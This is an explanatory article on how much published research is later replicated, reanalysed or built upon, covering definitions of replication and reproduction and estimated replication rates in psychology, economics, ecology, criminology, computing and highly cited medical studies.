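# How much published research is ever replicated, tested or built upon

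## What counts as checking a finding after publication

Scientists publish their research mainly as journal papers. Before a journal accepts a paper, an editor usually asks a few specialists to read it and comment, which is called peer review. The review is brief, the reviewers usually work from the manuscript alone, and they finish before anyone else has tried to use the result. Confidence in published research therefore depends partly on whether other researchers later repeat the study, reanalyze its data, or do work that would fail if the paper were wrong.

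The belief that scientists check each other's findings often enough is old. The sociologist Robert Merton gave it its classic form in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which listed "organized skepticism", the detached scrutiny of beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, among the four norms of science and credited scrutiny by fellow experts with keeping fraud rare. He did not measure how much scrutiny took place. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, read him as saying that the mere possibility of replication did much to prevent fraud, because scientists who expect a check take care. That deterrent still requires some real chance of detection, and an error already in print can be corrected only if someone detects it.

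A *finding* is one claim that a paper supports with data or proof. A paper may contain several. A *later check* is any work after publication that could show a finding to be wrong, whether or not that was its purpose.

### One finding, from reading to replication

In an invented example, a team randomly picks half of 200 twelve-year-olds in one city to take a ten-minute walk, then gives all 200 an arithmetic test. The walkers score four points higher on average, and the team publishes a paper concluding that a short walk improves children's arithmetic.

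At least four things could be wrong with this finding. A coding error in the team's script may have given absent pupils a score of zero, when most of them were in the group that stayed indoors. The four-point difference may be due to chance, because random assignment happened to put stronger pupils in the walking group. Somebody may have fabricated the scores. Or the effect may be real in this city, where lessons run all morning without a break, but not elsewhere, in which case the conclusion about children in general would be false.

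Someone reading a paper can spot problems visible in the text, such as an average that 100 pupils could not produce or a generalisation from one city to all children, but cannot see a coding error. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, point out that even sceptical readers usually assume that a paper reports its analysis and numbers correctly, and question the design or interpretation instead.

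Another author might cite the paper in a list of ten references for the remark that exercise has many benefits. Nothing in that author's work depends on the four points. A citation that discusses the finding itself is a little better. A review article that compares the four points with the results of similar studies may show that the figure is far out of line. This is grounds for suspicion, though the comparison can't show whether the cause was error, chance or fraud. A reviewer who only repeats the number endorses the finding without adding evidence.

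Reuse means using something the study produced, such as its data, code or arithmetic test. A researcher who downloads the scores to compare boys with girls may happen to notice the zeros, or blocks of identical marks that no real classroom would produce. Reusing only the test provides no evidence about walking.

A study that builds on the finding relies more on it being true. Suppose a second team assumes that walking helps and compares walks of five, ten and twenty minutes. If walking does nothing, the three groups will score alike, and the team won't be able to tell whether only the length of the walk is unimportant or the walk itself is. The study would also have retested the original claim if it had included a fourth group that stayed indoors. *Dependent use* means using a finding in work that would fail, or come out differently, if the finding were false. A school that adds a morning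 walk because of the paper but never compares scores has also used the finding, but it wouldn't notice if the finding were false.

Much laboratory work falls between building on a finding and testing it. Peterson and Panofsky interviewed 60 members of the board of reviewing editors of the journal *Science* and distinguished two motives for repeating an experiment. In diagnostic replication, a researcher copies the original procedure faithfully to test the claim and is neutral about the outcome. In integrative replication, the researcher wants to use the result in their own project, trusts it at the outset, and adapts the procedure freely, for instance by substituting another reagent when the original is unavailable. The editors described integrative replication as common and purely diagnostic replication as rare. This evidence comes from the accounts of unusually senior scientists at wealthy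 institutions, not from direct observation. Still, it explains how scientists can sincerely report that results are repeated all the time while few papers announce a replication. When an adapted experiment fails, it can be unclear whether the original finding is wrong or a change, such as the new reagent, caused the failure.

*Reproduction*, one of two checks a researcher can make with the original data, means running that data and the original code again to see whether they produce the reported numbers. It catches copying errors, such as a four in the published table that was a one in the computer's output. It will not by itself catch a mistake in the code, because a faulty script returns the same wrong result every time. Finding that mistake requires someone to read the code against the paper's description or write it afresh. Nor will reproduction detect fabricated scores. It also requires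 access to the data, which were available for only about a quarter of the 600 social and behavioural science papers that Miske and colleagues sampled.

*Reanalysis* means analysing the original data again with different choices or methods. Leaving out absent pupils, for example, will shrink the effect, and if the file includes last year's marks, adjusting for them may also reveal that the walkers were stronger to begin with. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) note in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* that peer reviewers judge whether an analysis meets the standards of the field, but seldom establish whether another defensible analysis would have given a different answer. Aczel and colleagues gave the data behind each of 100 studies to at least five independent analysts, and about a quarter of the analyses did not reach the original conclusion.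 Such a discrepancy is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because almost anyone determined enough can find a defensible analysis that weakens a result.

A *direct replication* repeats the study with new data and with methods as close as possible to the original: new pupils from the same city, the same walk and the same test. It is the natural check for a chance result, because luck of that size is unlikely to recur. Invented scores should also fail to recur, although the replicators will not know whether the original result came from fraud or chance. If the new team writes its own script, the coding slip disappears and the two results differ. If it reuses the old script to stay faithful to the original, the zeros may carry over. A direct replication does not expose the false generalisation, because the pupils still come from the same city.

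In a *conceptual replication*, researchers test the same idea with new data and deliberately different methods. If an original study found that children did better at arithmetic after a walk, for example, researchers might have children skip rope before a spelling test. Better spelling scores would support the idea that light exercise sharpens attention, but if scores did not improve, a defender of the original study could blame the change of exercise or school subject. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) call a study a replication only if a result consistent with the earlier claim would raise confidence in it and a contrary result would lower it. Many conceptual replications, they argue, meet only the first condition. By that standard, a large number of successful conceptual replications may include very few tests that the original finding could have failed.

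Their criterion is hard to apply when the original researchers didn't state how widely their claim applied. *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide from FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods, treats such a claim as universal, so a failure to replicate it in another country does count against it. Such a failure would therefore count against the invented paper, with its sentence about "children".

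An *extension* applies the finding to a new population, setting or question, and may also retest it. Trying the walk in village schools abroad would expose the false generalisation. A failure there would not refute the original result for its own city.

Researchers cannot always tell beforehand whether a study will be a direct replication or an extension. The physiologist Otto Loewi showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical that slows the heart, but he and others then failed to repeat the experiment. Nosek and Errington recount that Loewi had used winter frogs, and that the frog's heart responds differently in summer. The failed attempts were therefore extensions to another season, although everyone had taken them for direct replications.

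### The same words in other fields

None of these terms has a settled meaning. *The Meaning of Failed Replications* (Clemens, 2015) compared decades of attempts to define replication in economics, statistics, political science, sociology, psychology and business research, and found incompatible definitions. In political science in 1995, one author counted getting the same numbers from the same data and code as replication, while another required independently collected data. FORRT reports that psychologists commonly use "replication" for work with new data and "reproduction" for work with the same data, and that economists and computational scientists may reverse the two terms or treat them as synonyms.

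Clemens proposed four labels of his own, sorted by what the follow-up study keeps from the original.

| Clemens's label | What stays the same | What changes | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Analysis, population, sample | Nothing | Reproduction |
| Reproduction | Analysis, population | Sample | Direct replication |
| Reanalysis | Population, often the sample too | Analysis | Reanalysis |
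| Extension | Analysis | Population or period | Extension |

The second row is the most likely to mislead, because Clemens's "reproduction" requires new data. His terms fit the other rows imperfectly. His "verification" checks the results against the analysis described in the paper, even if the code did something else, so it would include correcting the zeros in the walking study. He counts dropping outliers as extension, reasoning that a trimmed sample no longer represents the same population, but most researchers would call it reanalysis. The table has no row for conceptual replication, which changes the methods and often the population. Clemens cites with approval a psychologist who wants to abolish that term.

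Clemens separates replication from robustness testing to be fair to the original authors. Replication, which for him covers verification and reproduction, should on average give the same number as the original, so a discrepancy means a fluke, a mistake or fraud in one study or the other. Robustness tests, which cover reanalysis and extension, estimate something different, so a discrepancy shows only that the result depends on a choice about which competent people can disagree. The dispute over Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on government debt and economic growth involved both. One set of critics found coding errors, which is verification, and another critic tried alternative estimators and data, which tests robustness. When Clemens sorted 34 prominent critiques in economics and political science this way, only 35 per cent qualified as replications. Broader definitions in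 common use would have included all 34, so any count of replications depends heavily on the definition used.

Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Do Economists Replicate?*, add a requirement unrelated to data or methods. They reserve the term "policing replication", borrowed in part from Merton, for a study that directly challenges an earlier paper and names it in the title or abstract. They worry that much economics research retests old ideas implicitly and leaves readers to work out whether the new results undermine an earlier one. The results of the invented study of five-, ten- and twenty-minute walks could likewise contain evidence against the original without anyone making the connection.

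Every count also depends on what "replicated" means. In ordinary speech, "the study has been replicated" means that the result held up. FORRT and most people who measure how often replication happens use it to mean that somebody tried to replicate the study, whatever the outcome. The broader sense better suits a question about checking, because a failed attempt is also a check.

### Three rates that people confuse

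The *replication share* is the fraction of published papers that are themselves replications. The *ever-replicated share* is the fraction of a given set of original papers that at least one later study has replicated. The *success rate* is the fraction of replications that agree with the original. Writers call all three "the replication rate". Ankel-Peters and colleagues compared three reviews of economics whose headline figures ranged from 0.1 to 60 per cent. Differences in definition explain much of that spread, but the reviews also measured different quantities.

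A field's replication share can be tiny while the ever-replicated share among its most discussed papers is much larger, because replicators do not choose their targets evenly. If a field publishes 10,000 papers in a decade and 50 of them are replications, its replication share is 0.5 per cent. If 40 of those 50 each test a different one of the field's 200 most discussed papers, then 20 per cent of those 200 have been replicated, and a survey confined to them would overstate how often the field's papers are replicated. The other ten replications are spread across the remaining 9,800 papers, so only about one in a thousand of those has been replicated.

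Researchers do favour prominent work when choosing what to replicate. Sukhtankar (2017), in *Replications in Development Economics*, found that replicated papers had 833 citations on average and the rest had 232. This is a sensible use of scarce effort, but it means that the ever-replicated share in leading journals does not represent the whole literature. Across a whole literature, the ever-replicated share and the replication share should be close if each replication covers one original. A paper that retests several findings raises the ever-replicated share (one paper in Sukhtankar's sample reanalysed five randomised trials), while repeated attempts on the same famous result keep it down. The shares also depend on where replications are counted. A survey of originals can include replications in any journal or in unpublished working papers, while the replication share of a set of journals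 includes only replications published in those journals.

The success rate of replications is independent of how many findings are replicated. A field could replicate ten findings out of a million and confirm all ten. The rate depends on what counts as agreement, which might mean a statistically significant effect in the same direction, an effect of similar size, or a pooled estimate that stays above zero. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) cites a review that catalogued 50 ways of measuring replication success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 criteria to one set of replications and found success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent.

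Selection also distorts the share of replications that confirm the original finding. Tyner and colleagues drew their candidate papers at random, but feasibility then determined which replications went ahead. Replications published individually in journals are selected differently. Of the published replications Sukhtankar found, only one fully confirmed the original, and he took this as a sign that economics journals have little interest in publishing confirmations.

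## How often papers report replications, field by field

The best-known estimate, from psychology, is that about 1 per cent of publications report a replication. In *Replications in Psychology Research*, Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) searched for the word "replication" in everything published since 1900 by the 100 psychology journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). About 1.6 per cent of publications contained it. An author may use the word only to call for a replication, or to remark that someone else's result failed to replicate, so the team read 500 of the matching articles, chosen at random, and judged that 68 per cent reported a replication. Multiplying the two unrounded figures gives 1.07 per cent.

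A later count in the same kind of journal gave a rate one-fifth as high. For the conference talk *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology*, a team searched the 100 highest-impact psychology journals by keyword for the years 2010 to 2021 and checked the results by hand. They found 169 direct replications among 84,834 empirical articles, or 0.2 per cent. Of 88 journals, 54 had published none.

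This doesn't mean that psychologists had begun to replicate less, because the team counted an article only if a direct replication of previously published work was one of its main contributions. Katherine Corker reviewed the manuscript for a journal and later posted her signed review on PREreview, a site for open reviews. She objected that the count leaves out direct replications that appear as one study among several in a paper about something else. She thought the 0.2 per cent figure was very conservative and worried that a casual reader would assume it included them. The figure also omits every conceptual replication.

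Both counts began with a search and covered only leading journals. *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2021) instead drew 250 articles at random from 1,323 psychology journals and examined them by hand. Of the 188 that analysed data, 10 (5 per cent) claimed to include a replication. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

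### Counts from other fields

The reported rate is even lower in economics. Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues (2019), in *Replication studies in economics*, found that 0.1 per cent of publications in the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014 were replication studies. Like Sukhtankar in development economics, they found that replicators favour prominent work. Articles with higher impact and articles by authors at leading institutions were more likely to be replicated, but articles in the five most prestigious journals were less likely to be.

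*Facts Are More Important Than Novelty* (Makel and Plucker, 2014) reports 221 replications among the 164,589 articles that the 100 leading education journals had published, or 0.13 per cent. *Assessing the replication landscape in experimental linguistics* (Kobrock and Roettger) estimates that one in 1,250 articles in that field contains a direct replication by independent researchers, based on a search of more than 50,000 articles and a close reading of 274.

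The lowest figure comes from ecology. For *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution*, Kelly (2019) used a program to search the introductions and discussions of 38,730 open-access papers for words beginning with "replic", then read the sentences containing them. Many referred to DNA replication or to replicated treatments within one experiment. Only nine papers, about one in 4,300, claimed to have replicated an earlier study. Kelly counted only studies that tested the same hypothesis on the same species, although ecologists frequently repeat a study on a different species.

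For *Replication in criminology*, McNeeley and Warner (2015) read every article that five leading criminology journals published from 2006 to 2010, rather than relying on a search. They counted an article as a replication if its authors presented it as repeating an earlier study's methods with at most very minor changes, even if it also extended the earlier work. Of the 691 articles, 16 (2.3 per cent) were replications, six on the same population as the earlier study and ten on a new one. By the same procedure, replications made up 1.4 per cent of articles in five top natural-science journals and 2.8 per cent in five top social-science journals.

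Four of those five social-science journals publish economics or finance, so the 2.8 per cent is surprisingly high compared with Mueller-Langer and colleagues' 0.1 per cent. The two figures cover different periods, and the fifth journal, in psychiatry, may have supplied many of the replications. The gap may also arise because economists often begin a paper by repeating an earlier analysis, then extend it. McNeeley and Warner counted such papers, but a count of formal replication studies may not include them.

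The most recent figures come from computing. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues, 2026) searched the full text of 2,516 papers published between 2019 and 2025 in three conferences and two journals, and found 63 replications, or 2.5 per cent. In research on how people handle security and privacy software, *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (Mack, Berens and colleagues, 2026) found 24 replication papers in 13 conferences and workshops over ten years. None repeated the original study exactly, and about two thirds changed more than one aspect of it.

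Biomedicine is the hardest field to rank by how often its papers report replications. In *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, Cobey, Fehlmann and colleagues (2023) looked for replication studies published in 2018 and 2019 in biomedicine, health sciences, psychology, economics and education. They screened 11,224 records and kept 47 papers, which reported 177 replications, only six of them in biomedicine. The 11,224 records are search results, not everything the five fields published, so dividing 47 by 11,224 would not give the share of papers that report replications.

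Cobey and colleagues also left out papers whose authors called them replications but used a new method, and papers whose main purpose wasn't replication. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described replication in medicine as commonplace and expected. That could also be true if medical researchers who run a second trial of the same treatment seldom call it a replication.

| Field and source | Articles covered | What the researchers looked for | Share |
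|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Makel and colleagues | 100 leading journals since 1900 | Actual replications among articles containing the word | 1.07% |
| Psychology, *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology* | 84,834 in leading journals, 2010–2021 | Direct replication as a main contribution, by keyword | 0.2% |
| Psychology, Hardwicke and colleagues | 188 from a random sample, 2014–2017 | Any claim to include a replication, by hand | 5% |
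| Economics, Mueller-Langer and colleagues | Top 50 journals, 1974–2014 | Formal replication studies | 0.1% |
| Education, Makel and Plucker | 164,589 in 100 leading journals | Replications, by text search | 0.13% |
| Ecology and evolution, Kelly | 38,730 open-access papers | Claimed replications on the same species, by text-mining | 0.023% |
| Criminology, McNeeley and Warner | 691 in five leading journals, 2006–2010 | Repeats of an earlier study's methods, by reading | 2.3% |
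| Natural sciences, including medicine, McNeeley and Warner | 6,637 in five top journals, 2006–2010 | The same | 1.4% |
| Biomedicine, Cobey and colleagues | Database records, 2018–2019 | Papers describing themselves as replications | 6 studies, no share |
| Computing education, Garcia and colleagues | 2,516 in five venues, 2019–2025 | Replications, by full-text search and reading | 2.5% |

### What a keyword search leaves out

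Many of these counts depend on authors using one particular word where a search can find it. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging*, published in 2026 in the same journal as Makel and colleagues' estimate, challenges that estimate. It reports four studies, two of them preregistered (with plans recorded in advance) replications and extensions of the earlier work. These sampled psychology articles from before 2012 without searching for any word first. In nearly 20 per cent of the 1,224 articles, the authors used "replication" or a variant of it to state an aim of the study, to report duplicating earlier methods, or to describe re-examining an earlier finding.

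The gap arises mainly because a bibliographic database holds only a few details of each article, such as its title and abstract, so a search of "all fields" does not cover the full text. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* reports that such searches miss around 90 per cent of the articles that discuss replication and over 80 per cent of those whose authors identify a replication. Makel and colleagues' summary uses the phrase "in text" for where the term appeared, which a reader could easily take to mean the full text. Garcia and colleagues did search full texts, and about a quarter of the papers they searched contained a form of the word. They covered another field and period, but the difference from 1.6 per cent is very large.

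To see how the counts can differ, suppose a team publishes an article with three experiments on exercise and attention. The second repeats the walking study from the previous section with new pupils, and the team writes in the methods section that it "replicated" that study. The title and abstract cover only the new results from the third experiment.

A database search will not find this article, but someone reading articles in full, as Hardwicke and colleagues did, would count it. The team that arrived at 0.2 per cent would have excluded it even if their search had found it, because the replication is not a main contribution. If the authors had instead written that they "used the same walk and the same test, and again found higher scores", the experiment would be just as good a check, but anyone counting only experiments described as replications would miss it. *Estimating the Prevalence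 of Replication Research Is Challenging* notes that authors frequently describe retesting a result without calling it a replication.

If close to 20 per cent of psychology articles identify some replication, and a database search misses more than 80 per cent of those articles, relying on the search would by itself lower the figure to below 4 per cent. The rest of the fall to 1.07 per cent probably comes from a stricter definition of replication and from including articles back to 1900, since Makel and colleagues found that replications were more common in recent decades.

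Earlier estimates of author-identified replication in behavioural research ranged from 1 to 76 per cent. The 2026 paper attributes this range to differences in discipline and subdiscipline, the sections of the article that researchers read, the features that qualified a study, and the terms they accepted.

Special education shows how much the last two matter. The University of Virginia's *Replication Research in Special Education* reports that in 0.5 per cent of articles, the authors said they were seeking to replicate a published finding. *A Replication by Any Other Name* (Cook, Collins and colleagues, 2016) dropped the requirement that authors say so and examined 83 studies of teaching programmes and similar interventions. It counted 26 of them (31 per cent) as replications under a broad definition, though the Institute of Education Sciences, the US government's education research agency,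 reports that few of the authors had described them that way. Part of the gap must also come from the choice of intervention studies, which are easier to repeat than much of the field's other research.

Kelly's two counts in ecology differ even more. In 2006 Kelly classified papers from three behavioural-ecology journals and found that 25 to 34 per cent were partial or conceptual replications and none was exact. The 2019 search found only 0.023 per cent across ecology and evolution, about a thousandth of the earlier share. Kelly suggests that the search missed conceptual replications because researchers seldom use the word "replication" for them. Later writers can cite the 2006 study for very different views, depending on which kinds of replication they count. McNeeley and Warner, for example, cite it as finding no true replications.

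None of these figures is simply wrong, so which one to use depends on the question. In leading psychology journals, 0.2 per cent of articles are published mainly to repeat an earlier study. The familiar 1 per cent is the share of articles that contain a replication and also have the word in their database record, which few people would want to know. Hardwicke and colleagues' 5 per cent is the best available estimate of the share of psychology articles with data that claim to include a replication.

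In nearly 20 per cent of articles, the authors say somewhere that they replicated something. This shows that psychologists do not ignore earlier work, but it overstates how often they check it. An author who reports having "replicated the procedure" of an earlier study may be using its method to ask a new question, which, as with the borrowed arithmetic test, provides no evidence about the earlier finding. Hardwicke and colleagues also examined whole articles but found a rate of 5 per cent, so the limits of databases cannot explain the gap. The difference probably comes mostly from what was counted as replication, though Hardwicke and colleagues also sampled later years.

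The same reasoning suggests that better searching would not bring every field up to 20 per cent. McNeeley and Warner read everything and Garcia and colleagues searched full texts, yet both found rates between 1 and 3 per cent, because they required an article to repeat an earlier study, not just mention one. For articles that openly retest an earlier study, a few per cent is a more defensible estimate than 0.1 or 20. That estimate excludes unlabelled retests, which nobody has counted well across a whole discipline.

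A replication is also less useful when it isn't labeled as one. Ankel-Peters and colleagues worried about this with implicit retests in economics, and Matthew Makel told Inside Higher Ed that such "masked" replications don't fully serve their purpose.

Psychologists' own estimates are closer to the broad count than to the narrow ones. In *Australian and Italian Psychologists' View of Replication*, Agnoli, Fraser and colleagues (2021) asked academics what percentage of published psychology studies are replications. The median answer was 13 per cent in Australia and 20 per cent in Italy. Agnoli and colleagues called these substantial overestimates, comparing them with figures of 1 and 5 per cent. The answers are certainly too high by the definition respondents were given, which covered only studies with the same population, methods and analysis. But many respondents may have been thinking of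 everything they had seen described as a replication, in which case they were not far off.

### Whether the share has risen

Psychologists began to argue about replication in earnest in the early 2010s, after several well-known results failed to hold up. Makel and colleagues' 1 per cent and Hardwicke and colleagues' 5 per cent come from methods too different to show that replication has become five times as common. The nearly 20 per cent in the 2026 paper comes from articles published before 2012, so a high count from reading recent articles is not evidence of reform.

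Only counts that use one method throughout can show a trend. Makel and colleagues found that the share of replications in psychology had been rising for some decades before the debate began. Social Science Space reported that the rate in education, 0.13 per cent, was already about four times what it had been 25 years earlier. *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology* reports a further increase between 2010 and 2021, but direct replication articles remained very rare, with 169 in those twelve years, or about 14 a year across all the journals.

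Garcia and colleagues provide the newest comparison by repeating an earlier review's search of the same five venues. The earlier review found 54 replications among 2,269 papers from 2009 to 2018, or 2.38 per cent. The new figure is 2.50 per cent, and chance alone could produce a much larger difference. After 2019, the yearly share varied between about 2 and 3 per cent with no clear trend. One of the two journals ran a special issue of replications in 2022 and published four replications that year. Without those four, the new share would have been slightly lower than the earlier one.

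The study that should provide the best evidence for psychology as a whole did not count replications. *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) followed up earlier work with a new random sample of 200 articles from 2022. The share with accessible data had risen from 2 to 14 per cent, and the share with an accessible preregistration from about 2 to 7 per cent. These changes make a study easier to check, but the follow-up cannot show whether anyone had made use of them.

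Journal policy is the most obvious thing reformers can change. In *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology*, the 30 per cent of journals with a policy of considering replications were about eight times as likely as the rest to publish them. It is unclear how much of this difference the policies caused. Editors who like replications will both adopt such a policy and accept replications, and authors will send replications to journals that openly welcome them, which moves papers between journals without increasing the total. Corker also noted that the public database of journal policies is updated only sporadically, so its entries may not match the policy in force when an article appeared. Mueller-Langer and colleagues found signs that compulsory data sharing may also increase replication in economics.

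A more specific policy can encourage replication, as it does in the security field. The Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security has asked for replications for a decade, and it tells authors to begin their titles with the word "Replication". If every journal did this, replications would be easy to find. Mack and colleagues found almost half of their 24 papers at the symposium. Several of the other venues require authors to be open about their methods but never mention replication. The symposium also warns authors that replicating an obscure study with little influence is less valuable, which steers replicators further towards prominent work.

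Editors can publish replications only if researchers submit them. McNeeley and Warner cite a 1990 survey of 288 current and former editors in the social and behavioural sciences. Of these editors, 42 per cent had never received a direct replication to consider, and only 5 per cent said they explicitly encouraged them.

### Replications that nobody publishes

Researchers carry out more replications than they publish. In Agnoli and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of the Australian psychologists and 55 per cent of the Italians said that they or their students sometimes or often replicate studies, even under the strict definition. Yet 77 and 78 per cent, respectively, had published no replication in the previous five years. Agnoli and colleagues suspect that many of these replications were undergraduate projects, and they could not tell whether the researchers had tried to publish them. In addition,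 15 per cent of the invited Australians and 26 per cent of the invited Italians took part, and people who care about replication may have been more willing to answer.

When asked about obstacles, two thirds of those who answered in each country mentioned the difficulty of publishing. Computing education researchers have had similar trouble. Garcia and colleagues describe a 2016 survey of 73 of them, in which 18 per cent had published a replication and another 19 per cent had tried to publish one and failed.

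In laboratory biology, most unpublished checking probably happens in the course of other work, as the editors described to Peterson and Panofsky in interviews. The Institute for Progress, an American policy research organisation, points out that failures in these implicit replications can go unreported for years. A student who cannot recreate a highly cited result will often assume they made a mistake and move on, and then someone in another laboratory spends months on the same attempt.

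## How many findings have been replicated at least once

To measure what share of findings has been replicated at least once, researchers choose a fixed set of original studies, wait some years, and then search for replications of each one. This is slow, so most such projects follow a small set of papers from leading journals.

### Seventy papers from one economics journal

Berry, Coffman and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics*, took the 2010 volume of the *American Economic Review*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, and removed theoretical papers, comments and conference proceedings, which left 70 empirical papers. In June 2016 they collected the articles in the top 200 economics journals that cited any of the 70. The five of them divided the reading, mostly by specialty, and coded 1,546 citing papers.

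For each citing paper, the coder judged whether it reported results that "speak directly to the veracity" of the original. The paper did not have to call itself a replication, so this method avoids the main weakness of keyword searches. The team counted 52 replications, or 3.4 per cent of the citing papers. Of the 70 originals, 20 (29 per cent) had been replicated at least once. If robustness tests and extensions also count, the number rises to 42, or 60 per cent.

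All 52 papers checked the original result as part of work with some other purpose, so none was a pure replication. A new experiment might, for example, include the original treatment as its control condition. The checks were mostly independent, since 48 of the 52 papers had no author in common with the original. Under Clemens's narrower labels, the team found no verifications and only two reproductions among the same 1,546 papers.

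Five of the 20 papers had at least five replications each and together account for about 60 per cent of the total. Three had two replications and 11 had one. Just over half of the behavioural and experimental papers had a replication, compared with 12 to 33 per cent in other fields, perhaps because laboratory experiments are relatively cheap to repeat.

The 29 per cent is probably too low. Almost half of the articles citing the 70 papers appeared outside the top 200 economics journals, and the team did not code those. The share was also still rising steadily when they stopped counting. However, they defined replication generously. Ankel-Peters and colleagues point out that Berry and colleagues coded a study of Indian farmers and a water-saving technology as a replication of a study of how pineapple farmers in Ghana learn about fertiliser from each other. If the Indian farmers had learned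 nothing from their neighbours, few readers would have concluded that the Ghanaian result was wrong.

### How 3 per cent becomes 29 per cent

The two percentages are consistent. Each original had about 22 coded citing papers. If 3.4 per cent of those are replications, there are 0.74 replications per original on average. The originals that were replicated at least once had an average of 2.6 replications, so dividing 0.74 by 2.6 gives the share of originals with any replication, 29 per cent.

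In general:

ever-replicated share = (citing papers per original × fraction of citing papers that replicate it) ÷ average number of replications per replicated original

This is true by definition if every replication cites its original, so it is not evidence of anything, but it shows what the share depends on. At the same 3.4 per cent rate, a paper that only five others cite would have 0.17 replications on average, even if researchers in its field are as conscientious as those who cited the 70. If replicators keep returning to the same few originals, the number of replications can grow without the share rising.

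*Replication Studies* (2026), for example, covers 86 replications of earlier data visualisation experiments, but only 48 originals. Of these originals, 33 had one replication each, and a 1984 paper on how people perceive graphs had 15.

Growth in the literature can raise the share of older papers that have been replicated without raising the share across all papers. Suppose a field's output grows by 4 per cent a year, 1 per cent of each year's papers are replications, and each of these repeats a different paper published seven years earlier. If the field published 10,000 papers one year, it publishes about 13,200 seven years later, including 132 replications. So 1.3 per cent of those 10,000 papers have been replicated, which is more than the 1 per cent of papers that are replications. But there is still only one replication for every hundred papers to date, because nobody has yet replicated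 any paper from the last seven years, and recent papers make up a large part of the total in a growing field.

Growth in published research does not lower the share of findings that are ever replicated, so long as replications grow at the same pace. If output doubles while the number of replications stays the same, the share will eventually fall by half.

### Why a similar count found only 6 per cent

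Sukhtankar found a much lower rate in development economics. Of 1,138 empirical papers published in ten leading economics journals between 2000 and 2015, 71 (6.2 per cent) had been replicated. Excluding replications that existed only as working papers, the figure was 37 (3.3 per cent). The rate was higher for randomised trials, at 15 out of 120 (12.5 per cent), although a single paper contained the replications of five of those 15.

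Prestige probably explains little of the gap, even though all 70 papers that Berry and colleagues studied came from one top journal. Those papers had 228 Google Scholar citations on average and the development papers had 269, though many of the development papers had been out for longer. Once Sukhtankar allowed for citations, publication in one of the five most prestigious journals made no clear difference in his main analysis.

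Ankel-Peters and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to definitions. Sukhtankar counted only studies that fitted one of Clemens's four categories, which he considered narrower than Berry and colleagues' test. However, Berry and colleagues also recorded those categories, and found that 40 per cent of their originals had at least a reanalysis or extension in Clemens's sense. Sukhtankar also counted reanalyses and extensions as replications, but his figure was 6.2 per cent.

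The search method is therefore the most likely cause of most of the difference. Sukhtankar looked up each paper on Google Scholar, searched the articles citing it for "replication" and related words, then read the abstracts and introductions of the matches. He also consulted several replication databases. He acknowledged that this mostly finds papers labeled as replications, and that economists avoid the word because they don't want their work to look derivative. Specialists who read every citing paper will find many more studies, including some, like the one of Indian farmers, that barely test the original finding.

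Ankel-Peters and colleagues then applied their stricter test, which counts only policing replications, to both sets. Only one of Berry and colleagues' 52 replications met it, compared with 50 of Sukhtankar's 71. By this standard, 1.4 per cent of the *American Economic Review* papers have ever been replicated, and 2.6 per cent of the development papers, or 4.4 per cent with working papers. The large gap between the two sets has disappeared, though a single replication is too few to rank them. In leading economics journals, then, between a quarter and a third of papers receive some later evidence on whether they are right, and a few per cent are openly challenged.

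### Highly cited medical studies

The figures are higher in medicine, at least for its most prominent research. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) followed 49 studies of treatments or preventive measures, published between 1990 and 2003 and each cited more than 1,000 times. Forty-five concluded that the treatment worked. Ioannidis then looked for other studies of the same question that were of similar size or better designed.

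He found such studies for 34 of the 45, or 76 per cent. They supported 20 of the originals, contradicted seven, and found a weaker or more limited effect for another seven. One of the contradicted studies had observed 44 per cent fewer coronary events among women taking hormones after the menopause. Eleven years later a large randomised trial found that hormone treatment increased such events by 29 per cent.

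The other 11 studies had no comparable retest, but not always because of neglect. One had shown that folate supplements reduce the risk of neural tube defects, which are serious malformations of the brain and spine. Later researchers studied how much folate to give and in what form. Ioannidis notes that the first evidence can be so strong that researchers consider it unethical to repeat the trial and leave half the participants without the treatment. For two of the heart drugs on his list, however, he says only that nobody had run another similar trial.

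*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) covered 89 clinical studies with more than 2,000 citations each and found an eligible replication for 24 of them (27 per cent). That is about a third of the share found in the earlier study of the same kind. Twenty of the 24 replications agreed with the original.

Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues may have found replications less often than Ioannidis because of their methods, rather than because medical researchers had become less diligent. They required a replication to match the original's patients, treatment, comparison and outcome at least broadly, and to have either a stronger design or at least as many participants. They point out that Ioannidis was less strict. They also searched in early 2020, when their newest originals were little more than a year old. Even with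 written criteria, two evaluators who searched independently chose the same replication only 36 per cent of the time, although they mostly agreed once each could see the other's choice.

In their sample, replication depended heavily on whether a field had a routine reason to test a result again. All seven of the phase 1 trials, which are small early tests of a new drug, were replicated, but only 17 of the 81 randomised trials were. A drug that looks promising in a phase 1 trial normally has to go through larger trials before regulators approve it, but nobody is obliged to repeat a large trial that has succeeded.

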